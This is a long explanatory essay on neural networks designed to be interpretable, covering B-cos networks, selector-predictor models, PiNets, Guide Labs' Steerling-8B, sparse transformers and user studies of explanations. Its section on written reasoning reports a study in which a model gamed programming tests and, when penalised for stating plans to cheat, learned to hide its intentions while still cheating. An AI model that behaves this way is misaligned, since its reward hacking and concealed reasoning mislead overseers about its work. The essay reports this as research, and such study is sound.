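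A training penalty can discourage this overlap. *Curve Your Enthusiasm* (2023) penalises correlation between the outputs of different curves. In its example with two identical inputs, the penalty removed the correlation, but the outputs still depended on each other in a non-linear way. Zhang and colleagues add that if a penalised model drops one of two identical inputs, which one it keeps is arbitrary. They would prefer to show experts several equally good models, which at least lets the experts see that the models disagree.

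The problem is less serious when the inputs are not closely related. *The Quadrilateral Loss* (2026) compared four ways of fitting additive models on a benchmark and found that they produced very similar curves, even though one method produces stepped curves and the others smooth ones. Fine detail is less stable. On the intensive care data, Agarwal and colleagues got much more jagged curves when they changed the type of unit in their networks, while accuracy stayed about the same. A small jump in one model's curve, like the one at age 86, is therefore weak evidence about patients.

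### Weights chosen for each input

A curve for every pixel would be useless, because a dark pixel at the centre of a photograph may belong to a mole, a hair or a shadow. Some networks keep the weighted sum but compute new weights for every photograph. Ji and colleagues write this as

f(x) = α₁(x)x₁ + α₂(x)x₂ + … + α_N(x)x_N + φ₀

where each weight α depends on the whole input x and φ₀ is a constant.

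This form guarantees very little by itself. If a network receives the inputs 2 and 4 and gives a score of 6, the weights could be 1 and 1, 3 and 0, or infinitely many other pairs. In 2018, David Alvarez-Melis and Tommi Jaakkola introduced self-explaining neural networks, which restrict the choice of weights through a training penalty. The penalty pushes the weights towards the network's gradient, the rate at which the score changes when each input changes slightly. The weights 3 and 0 would incur this penalty if a small change to the second input altered the score.

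Their design can apply the weights to concepts the network learns for itself instead of to raw inputs. Lobet and Chiaromonte (2026), in *Aligned explanations in neural networks*, object that the score is then a product of two opaque computations, one for the concepts and one for the weights. An ordinary network has only one opaque computation, because the weights it applies to its learned features are fixed. The objection is fair unless something else establishes what the concepts mean.

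### B-cos networks

Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, restricted the weights through the network's structure. Each unit in an ordinary network computes a weighted sum of its inputs. A B-cos unit computes

output = (ŵ · x) × |cos(x, ŵ)|^(B−1)

Here ŵ is the unit's list of weights, scaled to length 1, and ŵ · x is the ordinary weighted sum. The cosine measures how closely the weights and the input point in the same direction. It is 1 when their directions match and 0 when they are perpendicular. The engineer chooses the number B, often 2. If B is 1, the extra factor disappears.

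An invented network with B = 2 receives the input (3, 4), which has length 5. Its first layer has two units. One has the weights (0.6, 0.8), which point the same way as the input, so the cosine is 1 and the output is 5. The other has the weights (0.8, −0.6), which are perpendicular to the input, so its output is 0. The second layer has a single unit with the weights (0.6, 0.8), which receives (5, 0) from the first layer. Its weighted sum is 3 and the cosine is 0.6, so the final score is 3 × 0.6 = 1.8.

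For any one input, the cosine factor is a fixed number, so an engineer can multiply it into the weights. The last unit then behaves like an ordinary unit with the weights 0.6 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.36, 0.48). The first layer's adjusted weights are (0.6, 0.8) and (0, 0). Multiplying the two layers' weights together gives (0.216, 0.288). Applying these to the original input gives 1.8, of which the first input contributed 0.65 and the second 1.15.

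The same method works for any number of layers:

f(x) = W_L(a_L) … W₂(a₂) W₁(x) x = W(x) x

Each W is one layer's adjusted weights, a₂ to a_L are the inputs to the later layers, and W(x) is a single matrix with one row for each possible answer. W(x) is different for every photograph.

Many ordinary networks also reduce to one matrix per input, plus a leftover term from the constants that their units add (Arya, Rao and colleagues, 2024, *B-cosification*). That matrix usually looks like noise to a person. B-cos networks drop the constants, so the contributions add up to the whole score. Their main advantage, though, is that people can recognise patterns in the matrix. A B-cos unit reaches its maximum output only when its weights match its input. Training rewards a high score for the correct class, so it pushes the weights towards patterns typical of that class. As a result, the matrix row for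 a class often resembles the object when drawn as a picture.

A contribution is a weight times a pixel value, so a black pixel, whose value is 0, could never contribute. This would be a problem in images of dark moles. B-cos networks therefore receive six numbers per pixel: the red, green and blue values, and 1 minus each of them.

### Accuracy and localisation

The latest results come from networks that process graphs, such as molecules made of atoms and bonds. Groß, Solanki and Wolf (2026), in *B-cos GNNs*, report small losses in accuracy and explanations that matched the known reasons better than those of the other methods they tested. For one task, they attached a ring with two halogen atoms to various molecules. The correct class depended on which halogen it was and where the two atoms sat on the ring, so only eight atoms determined the class. One of the other methods did worse in their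 tests than in its original publication, so the comparison may overstate the advantage of B-cos GNNs.

Results on chest X-rays were less favourable. *Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) measured the overlap between explanation maps and marked regions as their shared area divided by their combined area. On one dataset, the standard B-cos maps scored 1.6% and the best modified version 4.6%. Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method that highlights broad areas of an image, scored 15.6% on an ordinary network. B-cos maps pick out fine detail, so they probably can't fill a marked region, which lowers their score. But a doctor who wants to know where the disease is may still prefer the broad highlight.

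Training a B-cos network from scratch takes a lot of computation, so Arya and colleagues converted networks that were already trained. They removed the constants, raised B from 1 to 2, and trained them a little further. Conversion reached the same accuracy as training from scratch, 4.7 times faster for one design and 9 times faster for another.

Böhle, Singh and colleagues (2023), in *B-cos Alignment for Inherently Interpretable CNNs and Vision Transformers*, found that the loss in accuracy on ImageNet varied widely between models. A B-cos version of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, identified 75.9% of the images, 0.2 points fewer than the original. The loss was 5 points for a newer design, ConvNeXt-Tiny, and 10 points for the smallest vision transformer. Some large transformers lost no accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising B from 1.25 to 2.5 made the explanations easier to read but lowered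 accuracy from 93.8% to 92.4%.

To test the explanations, the researchers arranged nine photographs of different classes in a grid and measured what share of the positive credit for each class fell on the photograph of that class. An even spread would score 11%. The B-cos ResNet-50 scored 90%, while integrated gradients, a popular post-hoc method, scored about 27% on an ordinary ResNet-50. But the researchers built the grids from photographs that the networks had classified correctly and with most confidence. The test also can't distinguish a network that recognises a dog from one that recognises its collar, since both are in the same photograph.

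### An exact sum with opaque weights

In the invented B-cos network, the first input contributed 0.65 to the score of 1.8. Setting that input to 0, so that the network receives (0, 4), lowers the score to 0.05, rather than to the 1.15 left by subtracting 0.65. The score drops further because removing the first input also changes the cosines, which reduces the weight on the second input from 0.29 to about 0.01.

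The contributions added up correctly in both cases. They divide the score for one input, but they don't predict what will happen when that input changes. The agreement condition from Guide Labs requires that prediction. A neural additive model meets the condition exactly, because each of its curves depends on only one input.

The same thing can happen with a photograph. Ink beside a mole could raise the weights on the pixels at the mole's edge. The map would then highlight the edge, and its contributions would add up to the exact score, even though the ink had determined the answer. The contributions show how much credit each pixel received but not why, because the rest of the network sets the weights.

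Böhle and colleagues found that an exact explanation can be hard to read. Some of their networks appeared to base every decision on the picture's border. These networks had learned to give all classes a high score from the border, then use the object to subtract from the scores of the wrong classes. The contribution maps showed this correctly, but a person looking for evidence of a bird would have seen only a bright border. Changing the target scores during training encouraged the networks to find positive evidence in the object instead.

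### Selected evidence

A stricter design hides most of the input. One part of the network, the selector, examines the whole photograph and picks a few pixels or patches. A second part, the predictor, receives only those and gives the answer. In the formula from Ji and colleagues, every weight is then either 0 or 1, and the engineer may fix how many can be 1. The selected pixels or patches are the explanation, and no information from the rest of the photograph can reach the predictor directly.

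The hidden part did reach the selector, however, and the selector can pass on what it found. Suppose it may reveal only one pixel, and that the leftmost and rightmost pixels are the same shade of grey in every photograph. They contain no information about the mole. Training can still produce this arrangement:

| Correct answer | Pixel the selector reveals | Predictor's answer |
|---|---|---|
| No melanoma | Left | No |
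| Melanoma | Right | Yes |

The selector makes the diagnosis from the whole photograph and encodes it in the position of one pixel. The predictor sees only that pixel, but it is as accurate as the selector because it reads the diagnosis from the position. Anyone who takes the pixel as the evidence for the diagnosis will be badly misled.

Neil Jethani and colleagues described this fault in *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) and proposed training the predictor on randomly chosen parts of the input, so that it can't learn to read the diagnosis from the position of the revealed pixel. If half the moles are melanomas, such a predictor will be right only half the time when it sees one grey pixel, and the fall in accuracy shows that the selector was encoding the diagnosis in the pixel's position. The fault would be harder to notice if the selector revealed pigment for melanomas and clear skin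 for harmless moles, because both choices would look sensible to a doctor even if the predictor used only the position.

Random training removes the code but doesn't make the selection balanced. If a mole has one irregular stretch of border and is smooth everywhere else, a selector may reveal only that stretch. The predictor then gives a reasonable answer based on incomplete evidence, and the doctor doesn't see what the selector left out.

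Attention is a softer kind of selection, in which a network gives each word of a text or patch of an image a non-negative weight, and the weights add up to 1. Researchers disagree about whether these weights explain anything. In *Attention is not Explanation* (2019), Sarthak Jain and Byron Wallace showed that a text classifier could often give nearly the same answer with very different attention weights. Sarah Wiegreffe and Yuval Pinter replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019) that one explanation isn't wrong just because another is possible, and that a trained network might never arrive at the alternative weights. Both points are sound, but they don't resolve a further problem in deep networks. Böhle and colleagues note that by the later layers, the numbers for one patch may contain information from many others, so a high weight on that patch doesn't mean that its pixels mattered.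 Attention is also only part of the computation, so the weights show how a network mixed its internal numbers at one step, rather than how much each part of the input contributed to the decision.

### Exact explanations that mean nothing

Lobet and Chiaromonte call an explanation aligned if the network computes its answer directly from it by a simple operation on features that people can interpret. In their view, B-cos networks don't qualify because the single matrix appears only after someone has multiplied all the layers together. In their own design, the pointwise-interpretable network (PiNet), an encoder processes the image and a decoder turns the encoder's output into a map with one coefficient for each pixel. In the last step, the network multiplies each coefficient by its pixel's value and adds up the results.

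Their most useful finding is that an aligned explanation can still be meaningless. They trained PiNets to recognise whether a simple drawing contained a triangle. Ideally, the coefficients would be high on the triangles and low everywhere else. Networks with a crude decoder that ignored how pixels are arranged classified at least 98% of the validation images correctly, but their coefficients located the triangles hardly better than chance. The encoder had apparently determined the answer early, and the decoder had spread it over the coefficients in a pattern that added up to the right score. As with the selector's code, the explanation carries the answer without showing the evidence for it.

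A decoder that preserved the layout of the image produced much better maps. Showing the networks the correct map for 25 of the 800 training images improved the maps substantially without reducing accuracy, and this version came close to locating the triangles perfectly. As with concept labels, a little direct information about what the explanation should contain was very effective. The standard PiNets produced better raw maps than Grad-CAM. Once the researchers had used the correct maps for the test images to tune a brightness threshold for each method, PiNets needed one of several extra training techniques to match Grad-CAM.

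Lobet and Chiaromonte also test whether an explanation is sufficient by filtering the image through its own map and running the network on what remains. If the answer stays the same, this suggests that the map kept the evidence the network needed. This check would not catch the left-and-right code, because a selector given a photograph with only the left pixel visible could choose the left pixel again.

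The same researchers then tried PiNets on satellite images of floods. One network learned from maps in which people had marked every flooded pixel. The PiNet had the same encoder and decoder but learned only from the total number of flooded pixels in each image. It estimated the flooded area more accurately, with an average error of 1,110 pixels compared with 2,582. But it detected only 80% of the flooded pixels, while the other network detected 90%. The PiNet's total could be accurate even when its map was not, because pixels it wrongly counted as flooded could make up for flooded pixels it missed.

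## Can language models be built to show their reasoning?

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. To choose each token, it computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary by multiplying a list of internal numbers, called the hidden state, by that token's weights and adding up the results. The last step of an image classifier works in a similar way, so the same methods can make this sum readable. But a language model has about 100,000 possible answers instead of two, and one reply may contain hundreds of such choices.

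Guide Labs tried this on a large scale with Steerling-8B, which has 8.4 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Its release post, *Steerling-8B* (2026), calls it the first interpretable model that can trace any token it writes to the prompt, to understandable concepts and to its training data. The technical report by Madsen and colleagues gives enough detail to check these claims.

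### From hidden state to token

Steerling-8B is a diffusion language model. During training, a program hides a random share of the tokens in a text, and the model learns to restore them. When the model writes, it fills in blocks of 64 tokens, in any order within a block. At each position, a transformer (the standard kind of network for text) produces a hidden state h of 4,096 numbers. A concept module then splits the hidden state into three parts:

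h = k̂ + û + ε

The first part, k̂, is a sum over 33,732 known concepts, which have labels. Each concept has an embedding, a list of 4,096 numbers learned in training. The module gives each concept an activation between 0 and 1, multiplies the embedding by it, and adds up the results. The second part, û, is the same kind of sum over 101,196 unknown concepts, which have no labels. The finished model uses only the 32 strongest known and 128 strongest unknown concepts at each position. The third part, the residual ε, is whatever remains of h.

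Multiplying each part by a token's weights W gives that part's contribution to the token's logit:

logit = k̂·W + û·W + ε·W

In an invented example with two numbers instead of 4,096, the hidden state is (3.5, 2) and the weights for the token "diversify" are (1, 2). The known concept "investing" has an activation of 0.5 and an embedding of (2, 0), so k̂ is (1, 0). An unknown concept has an activation of 0.8 and an embedding of (2.5, 2.5), so û is (2, 2). The residual is the remaining (0.5, 0). The known concept contributes 1.0 to the logit, the unknown concept 6.0 and the residual 0.5, for a total of 7.5.

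The sum would be exact for any concepts, because the three parts always add up to the hidden state that the transformer produced. If both activations were 0, for example, the residual would be the whole hidden state, (3.5, 2), and the logit would still be 7.5. The exact sum is therefore no evidence that the concepts contribute to the prediction. For the same reason, anyone who sets an activation to 0 has to hold the residual fixed, because recalculating it would restore what they had just removed.

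### Four losses and 33,000 labels

Whether the concepts do any work depends on training, which combines four losses.

- The language modelling loss penalises the model for giving a hidden token a low probability.
- The concept loss compares the known activations with labels. A label states that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk of text, but not where, so the loss combines the activations of all the chunk's tokens. If "investing" has activations of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.9 on three tokens, the probability that it occurs at least once is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.1 = 93%.
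- The reconstruction loss trains the unknown concepts to reproduce what remains of the hidden state after subtracting the correctly labelled concepts.
- The independence loss penalises correlation between the known and unknown parts, so that they don't carry the same information.

Training also removes some of the residual at random, which discourages the model from relying on it. To limit leakage, training sometimes replaces the model's known activations with the true labels. To measure the effect of this replacement, Madsen and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 5, how well the tokens that each concept promotes match its name. In a small test model, the rating reached about 3.7 when training kept using true labels half the time, but stalled near 2.6 when it phased them out early.

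The reconstruction loss makes the unknown concepts a kind of second residual. It trains them to capture whatever the labels miss, and the more they capture, the smaller the explicit residual becomes.

Nobody could label more than a trillion tokens by hand, so Guide Labs built a system called Atlas. A language model tagged 44 million chunks of text, and Atlas grouped the tags into concepts. A smaller model then labelled about 11 billion chunks. To check the concepts, the researchers showed people the words that were unusually common in texts with a given concept. People found a recognisable idea in the words in 55% of responses and judged the words incoherent in 17%. In a blind comparison on 34 concepts, people rated Atlas's names 3.98 out of 5 on average, names written by other people 3.50, and the names of similar but wrong concepts 2.72 or less.

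This is good evidence that Atlas gives sensible names to groups of texts, but it doesn't test grounding, because nobody in the study looked at Steerling's activations. Guide Labs reports that those activations detect known concepts in new text with an AUC of 96.2%. The correct answers in that test presumably came from Atlas too. If so, Steerling would be marked correct for reproducing a consistent mistake in Atlas's labels, as can happen with bird concepts labelled by CLIP.

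### How much the named concepts contribute

Madsen and colleagues report a "concept contribution" of 87.6% for the finished model, which leaves 12.4% for the residual. The 87.6% counts known and unknown concepts together, so the named concepts could account for a large or a very small part of it. In the invented example, the concepts' share is 7.0 out of 7.5, or 93%, but "investing", the only named concept, contributes just 13 of those 93 percentage points.

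An outside test suggests that known concepts may play only a small role. Morishige (2026), in *Can You See What's Inside?*, ran Steerling-8B on the sentence "Python is a popular programming language". Known concepts' share was only 7% to 18%, depending on the token, and unknown concepts made up the majority. The test covered only one sentence, and Morishige seems to have measured shares of the hidden state instead of the logit, so the results aren't directly comparable with the official figure. The concepts also varied in how well they matched their tokens. "Popular" activated a concept for "popular, famous" at 0.98, while the strongest concept for "Python" concerned data types in computer code.

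Another weakness of the official measure is that it adds up the sizes of the contributions and ignores their signs. Suppose the known concepts contribute +4, the unknown concepts −4 and the residual +1. By this measure, the concepts account for 8 out of 9, or 89%, but removing all of them would leave the logit unchanged at 1.

Guide Labs' earlier design, described in *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025), had no such residual, so the model's last step received only the known and unknown parts. When Madsen and colleagues compared the two designs on a small model, removing the residual raised the concept contribution to 100% by definition. It also lowered accuracy on HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a passage continues, from about 36% to 31%, where guessing gives 25%. They kept the residual. In the finished model, Guide Labs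 found that deleting the residual had only a small effect on several benchmarks. This is encouraging, but the test left the unknown concepts in place.

People can name unknown concepts after training, and Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* presents a sample of 50. The paper argues that post-hoc methods face an unavoidable ambiguity because there are infinitely many ways to split up a network's activations. Steerling has an advantage here because it computes with one particular split, but the names people give its unknown concepts are still post-hoc labels and need the same tests as any others.

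### Do the labels drive the output?

In an online forum discussion titled *Steerling-8B*, like the release post, a commenter objected that training activations to match labels could make a model look interpretable even if the concepts had no causal effect on its decisions.

This is not literally true of the last step. Setting "investing" to 0 and holding everything else fixed lowers the logit for "diversify" by exactly 1.0. But suppose the next-best token has a logit of 6.0, to which "investing" contributes nothing. "Diversify" still has the highest logit, at 6.5, so the model would have chosen the same word without the concept. An explanation with an accurate label and an exact contribution can therefore still leave out almost everything that determined the choice. Debot and Marra's test for side channels, applied to the unknown part and the residual, could show how often this happens.

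Steering provides some evidence about what causes the model's output. Madsen and colleagues steer the model towards a concept by adding the concept's embedding to the hidden states inside the transformer, before the concept module. They tested this on 72 random concepts. A language model scored the resulting text from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept and from 0 to 2 for quality. The combined score is the harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low.

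| Method | Concept present | Quality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
| Description of the concept in the prompt | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after the main training run | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after further training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

After the main run, steering brought out the concept more strongly than a prompt did, but it greatly reduced quality. It often failed for less frequent concepts, and about a third never became active no matter how strongly the researchers steered. They explain that the model had never met such changes in training, which breaks the validity condition. Further training, including short phases that rewarded the model for responding to added concepts, brought the combined score to about what a simple prompt had achieved earlier.

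Barbiero compared Steerling with other concept models, steering Steerling by adding embeddings to early layers and the others by changing their activations directly. Adding an embedding shows that a direction in the hidden state can change the text, but not that the displayed activation produced the original text.

Even an exact edit can have unwanted effects. When Madsen and colleagues subtracted a concept for publishing, the logits of "ISBN" and "Penguin" fell, but those of "problem" and "breakpoints" rose because their weights had the opposite sign. These increases followed exactly from the arithmetic, but users would not have wanted them. The method now lowers only the logits of tokens that a concept promotes. In Morishige's trials, strengthening a concept for landlord and tenant law turned general advice on renting a flat into a passage about evictions. Strengthening it further reduced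 the text to repeated tokens.

An outside study, *Interpretability without actionability* (2026), used Steerling-8B in a medical setting and got a less favourable result. It concludes that mechanistic methods cannot correct language models' errors even when the internal representations are nearly perfect. The paper describes Steerling's concepts as a curated medical collection, but Atlas covers subjects from law to computer code. A more specialised list might therefore do better.

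### The cost in accuracy

To find out whether the concept module worsens performance, Madsen and colleagues trained small models with and without it, using both diffusion and the usual left-to-right method. They then fitted curves relating loss to the amount of training computation. According to these curves, ten times more computation lowers the loss of a left-to-right model by about 13% without the module and 15% with it. For diffusion models, the figures are about 11% and 15%.

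Taken literally, the results show that models with concepts improve faster with scale. The researchers suspect a distortion, because the list of concepts is the same size in every model. The concept module makes up about 89% of the parameters in their smallest model, which puts that model at a disadvantage, but only 4% in Steerling. The results support the claim that the module's performance penalty doesn't grow with size, at least within the range tested. The report describes this range as three orders of magnitude, but the listed computation budgets differ by a factor of only about 50. Steerling used roughly 250 times as much computation as the largest of those budgets. The fitted curve predicted its loss fairly well (2.61, against an actual 2.72), but these experiments include no version of Steerling without the module, so the penalty at that size is an extrapolation.

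Steerling averaged 51.6% on seven benchmarks, about six points (roughly 10% in relative terms) below the 57.8% average of six open models of similar size. Those models ranged from 48.2% for LLaMA2 7B to 67.3% for OLMo 2 7B. The gap is wider on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, where Steerling scored 46.4% and four of the six models scored between 63% and 66%. The other models date from 2023 to early 2025, so they are no longer a demanding standard. They also used 2 to 16 times as much computation and different training data, so the gap can't be attributed to the concept module alone.

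The report's most surprising claim is that models become more interpretable as they grow. All four of its interpretability measures improved with more computation. But one of them, the concept contribution, can rise because unknown concepts replace part of the residual, even if named concepts explain no more than before.

### Topics and sources

In one example, a user asks whether to put all their savings into one stock, and Steerling recommends diversifying. The explanation for part of the reply lists "Risk and Danger", "Investing and Capital Markets" and "Second-Person Address" among the concepts that contributed most. These topics are plausible, but they don't form an argument, so the user can't tell whether the model compared possible losses or repeated a common piece of advice. The list also covers only the last step, after 32 transformer layers have computed the concept activations.

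Steerling also scores each word of the prompt using integrated gradients, a method that gradually changes the word's embedding from a marker for a hidden token into the real one and adds up the effects on the output. Steerling has an advantage over ordinary language models here because it was trained on texts with hidden tokens, so the starting point occurred in its training. The mixtures along the path did not, because a token in training is either hidden or visible, although Madsen and colleagues say that the model was trained on every state along the path.

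The third kind of explanation links the output to training data. The program averages the hidden states of a passage, converts the result into a list of 1,024 numbers, and looks for the most similar lists among those stored for the 11 billion training chunks. In its release post, Guide Labs refers to the training data that "drove the output". The later report more carefully calls the method a search for similar text, not an estimate of influence. To measure influence, researchers would need to know how the output would change if a passage had been missing from training. A passage can closely resemble the answer without having affected it, for example because thousands of other passages taught the model the same thing.

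### Transformers with few connections

Steerling leaves the transformer itself opaque. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) tried to make that part readable by training transformers in which most weights (the strengths of individual connections) are zero. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving only about one in 1,000 in the sparsest models. A concept can't easily be spread across many units when each unit has few connections, so training favors keeping each concept in one place.

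The researchers trained the models on Python code, then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible continuations, such as choosing whether to end quoted text with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, a program looked for the smallest circuit, or set of units and connections, that could do the task alone. It froze everything outside the circuit at its average value and required a loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The circuits in sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in dense models that predicted code equally well.

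The quotation mark circuit has only nine connections. One unit detects a quotation mark, and another registers whether it is single or double. A later step uses the first unit to find the mark and copies the second unit's value to the end of the text, where that value selects the matching mark.

Even if a circuit can do a task alone, the full model may not use it, because a duplicate elsewhere could be performing the task. Gao and colleagues therefore also removed the circuit, left everything else in place, and found that performance on the task dropped severely. A probe that only detects information in a network would not pass this test.

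Understanding one circuit also let the researchers predict a mistake. To decide whether a list needs one closing bracket or two, the model averages a signal for opening brackets over all the text so far and compares the average with a threshold. In an example with invented numbers, the threshold is 0.15. Two opening brackets in ten tokens average 0.2, so the model correctly writes two closing brackets. In 40 tokens, the same two brackets average 0.05, so the model writes only one. As the researchers predicted, long lists caused this error, even in dense models of similar ability. This is strong evidence for the explanation, because the researchers had not used these inputs to find it.

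Gao and colleagues fully worked out three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Some units in the quotation mark circuit had other roles elsewhere in the training data. Sparse models are also extremely inefficient to train and run, and the researchers doubt that such models will ever match the best ones. They could not get beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights without losing interpretability, while Steerling has billions of parameters. They also tried linking a sparse model to an existing dense one to explain the dense model's behaviour, with preliminary success. But the sparse model then becomes a post-hoc explanation, and researchers would have to prove that it matches the dense model.

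### One weight at a time

A circuit explains what some connections do in one task. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) asked whether a single weight has one describable role in everything the model does. Their program sets the weight to zero and finds the places in a text where the model's predictions change most. A language model then writes a rule for when the weight matters, such as "the token is a number from 200 to 202".

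To test a rule, the program removes the weight everywhere except where the rule applies. If removing the weight completely raises the loss by 0.010, but keeping it where the rule applies limits the rise to 0.001, the rule recovers 90% of the weight's effect. The program also runs the reverse test, keeping the weight only where the rule doesn't apply, which should recover almost nothing. A rule passes if it recovers at least 75% of the effect and the reverse test recovers at most 25%. The rule may apply to no more than half of the text, because otherwise "always" would get a perfect score.

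| Model | Weights that pass on one new text | Weights that pass reliably on ten new texts |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse code model | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on simple stories | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Sparse training clearly helps, and the advantage grows as the test becomes stricter. About a quarter of the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models passed reliably. Even so, 85% or more of the remaining weights have no reliable short description. The rules also describe only when a weight matters, not what it contributes, so a person could have a correct rule for every weight and still not know how the model reaches an answer.

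### Written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. This text is part of the computation in the sense that the model reads it as it continues. In a long multiplication, for example, the model may need the intermediate results it has written down. But ordinary training doesn't require the text to describe how the model reached its answer. Madsen and colleagues point out that a model can write a plausible argument and arrive at the answer for entirely different internal reasons.

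Training can make a model's written reasoning a less reliable guide to its behaviour. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a model trained on programming tasks that sometimes cheated by making the tests pass without solving the problem. It often wrote in its reasoning that it planned to do so. The researchers then penalised it for writing such plans. The model could have avoided the penalty by cheating less, but it learned to hide its intentions and went on cheating. Anyone reading only the reasoning would have seen an improvement. The researchers advise developers against putting strong training pressure on written reasoning.

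The forum objection to Steerling is based on a similar worry, that training on the explanation changes the explanation without changing the behaviour. The cases differ because Steerling's concept loss rewards the model for matching labels of a text's topics and tone, which it has no advantage in hiding. As a next step, Madsen and colleagues suggest rewarding a model for using some concepts and not others when it decides, which could create such an advantage. If engineers penalised a concept for deception, for example, the model could lower the penalty by moving the same information into its unknown concepts or the residual, where it would be unnamed in the explanation. The independence loss might make this harder, but it only removes linear overlap with the named concepts.

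### Are ordinary neurons already readable?

These designs all assume that ordinary networks are too tangled to read. Many neurons, the individual units of a network, seem to do several unrelated jobs. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons packs unrelated concepts together. If that is right, researchers have to untangle a network with a second model, such as a sparse autoencoder, or train it differently from the start.

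Nick Cammarata, a researcher at the company Goodfire who helped develop methods for studying neurons, disputed this in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* in October 2026. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and argues that researchers misread the best-known evidence. One famous neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars, but on a second look it was responding to a V shape they share. Almost no neurons in that network's last layer were easy to interpret, but 99% to 100% were once the architecture had been improved, with the same size and training data. Cammarata also holds that researchers can now understand most neurons in much larger models, including some with trillions of parameters.

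*Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) describes two results from a second Goodfire post. Removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in one type of language model raised the loss by only 2.9%, and automatically written descriptions of neurons could predict the neurons' behaviour.

A Newsroom America report (2026) on the essay summarises other researchers' objections. Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimates that researchers currently understand less than 0.01% of the best models' inner workings. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind thinks that Cammarata uses the word "readable" too loosely, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher Who Helped Prove AI* (2026).

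Cammarata and Hilton could both be right, because they are measuring different things. A neuron can have one clear function even if nobody knows how thousands of neurons combine to produce an answer. Merry and colleagues' regression with 10,000 factors had the same problem. In the two dense models, at most 1.5% of single weights had a reliable description, so readable neurons may still have unreadable connections. But those models were small, and Cammarata's evidence suggests that newer architectures are easier to read.

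testingthewaters also recalls why researchers wanted to understand these models in the first place, which was partly to anticipate harmful behaviour in situations that nobody had foreseen. A description that fits a neuron on ordinary text may not fit in such a situation.

If Cammarata is right, the case for weight-sparse transformers weakens the most, because they need far more computation to get readable units that ordinary training would produce anyway. Their remaining advantage would be that people can also follow the connections between units. The case for Steerling would change less. Ordinary neurons already meet the nativeness condition because they are part of the computation, but they get their names only when people study the trained network. Steerling's known concepts are named before training, so developers can choose in advance what to monitor. To justify the extra machinery,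 Guide Labs would have to show that these concepts predict and control the model's answers better than the best-described neurons in an ordinary model of the same size.

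## Do these explanations help people notice when a network is wrong?

If a network scores a mole with a plainly smooth border 0.9 for "irregular border", a doctor can catch the mistake, but only by comparing the score with the mole and acting on the difference. Tests on the network alone can't show whether people do this, so researchers have to run experiments with users.

### Four outcomes

Researchers studying the mole network could ask a doctor whether the explanation seems helpful, what the network will answer for the next mole, how much the doctor trusts the network, and whether the network's answer for this mole is right. Researchers often treat a good result on one question as evidence about the others, but a doctor could like an explanation, predict the network's answers perfectly and still accept its errors.

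Overall accuracy can also be the same whether or not people catch the network's errors. Suppose the network is right about 80 of 100 moles. One doctor accepts every answer, and so is right 80 times but catches none of the 20 errors. Another accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and rejects 10 of the 20 wrong ones, and so is also right 80 times but catches half of the errors. The difference shows only when results are reported separately for the cases the network got right and the cases it got wrong.

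*The human factor in explainable artificial intelligence* (Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues, 2025) defines trust as an attitude and reliance as a behaviour, measured by how far a model's advice changes a person's decision. It calls reliance appropriate when people rely on the model in cases where it is more accurate than they are and ignore it where it is less accurate.

Many studies collect only users' opinions. *A Systematic Review of User-Centred Evaluation of Explainable AI in Healthcare* (2025) lists questions researchers have asked clinicians, such as "Did the tool improve your accuracy in grading splenic injuries?", alongside studies that measured accuracy. Knab and colleagues found few user studies of any kind on concept bottleneck models. Those that exist often test whether the concept names are meaningful rather than whether people can use the explanations to make decisions or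 find faults.

### A formula in plain view

The largest experiments are several years old and used models much simpler than a neural network. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) asked 3,800 people to estimate the selling prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression. Linear regression is the simplest kind of additive model, in which every curve is a straight line.

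Some participants saw the model's weights, others saw only its predictions, and another group had no model. The model used either two facts about each apartment (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. The researchers made every version give the same predictions on the apartments they compared, so any difference in behaviour among participants who had a model came from the presentation.

In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of 12 apartments. For each apartment, participants who had a model guessed what it would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The last two apartments were unusual. One, which the researchers had invented, had one bedroom and three bathrooms in 726 square feet. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so its prediction of $1.5 million was far too high.

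People who saw the weights of the two-fact model were the best at guessing its predictions. But on ordinary apartments they followed it no more closely than others did, though following it more closely would have made them more accurate. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who saw the weights corrected the model less than people who did not. Those who saw the two-fact model's weights estimated $1.48 million on average, almost the same as the model's prediction, even though the screen showed that the model added $350,000 per bathroom.

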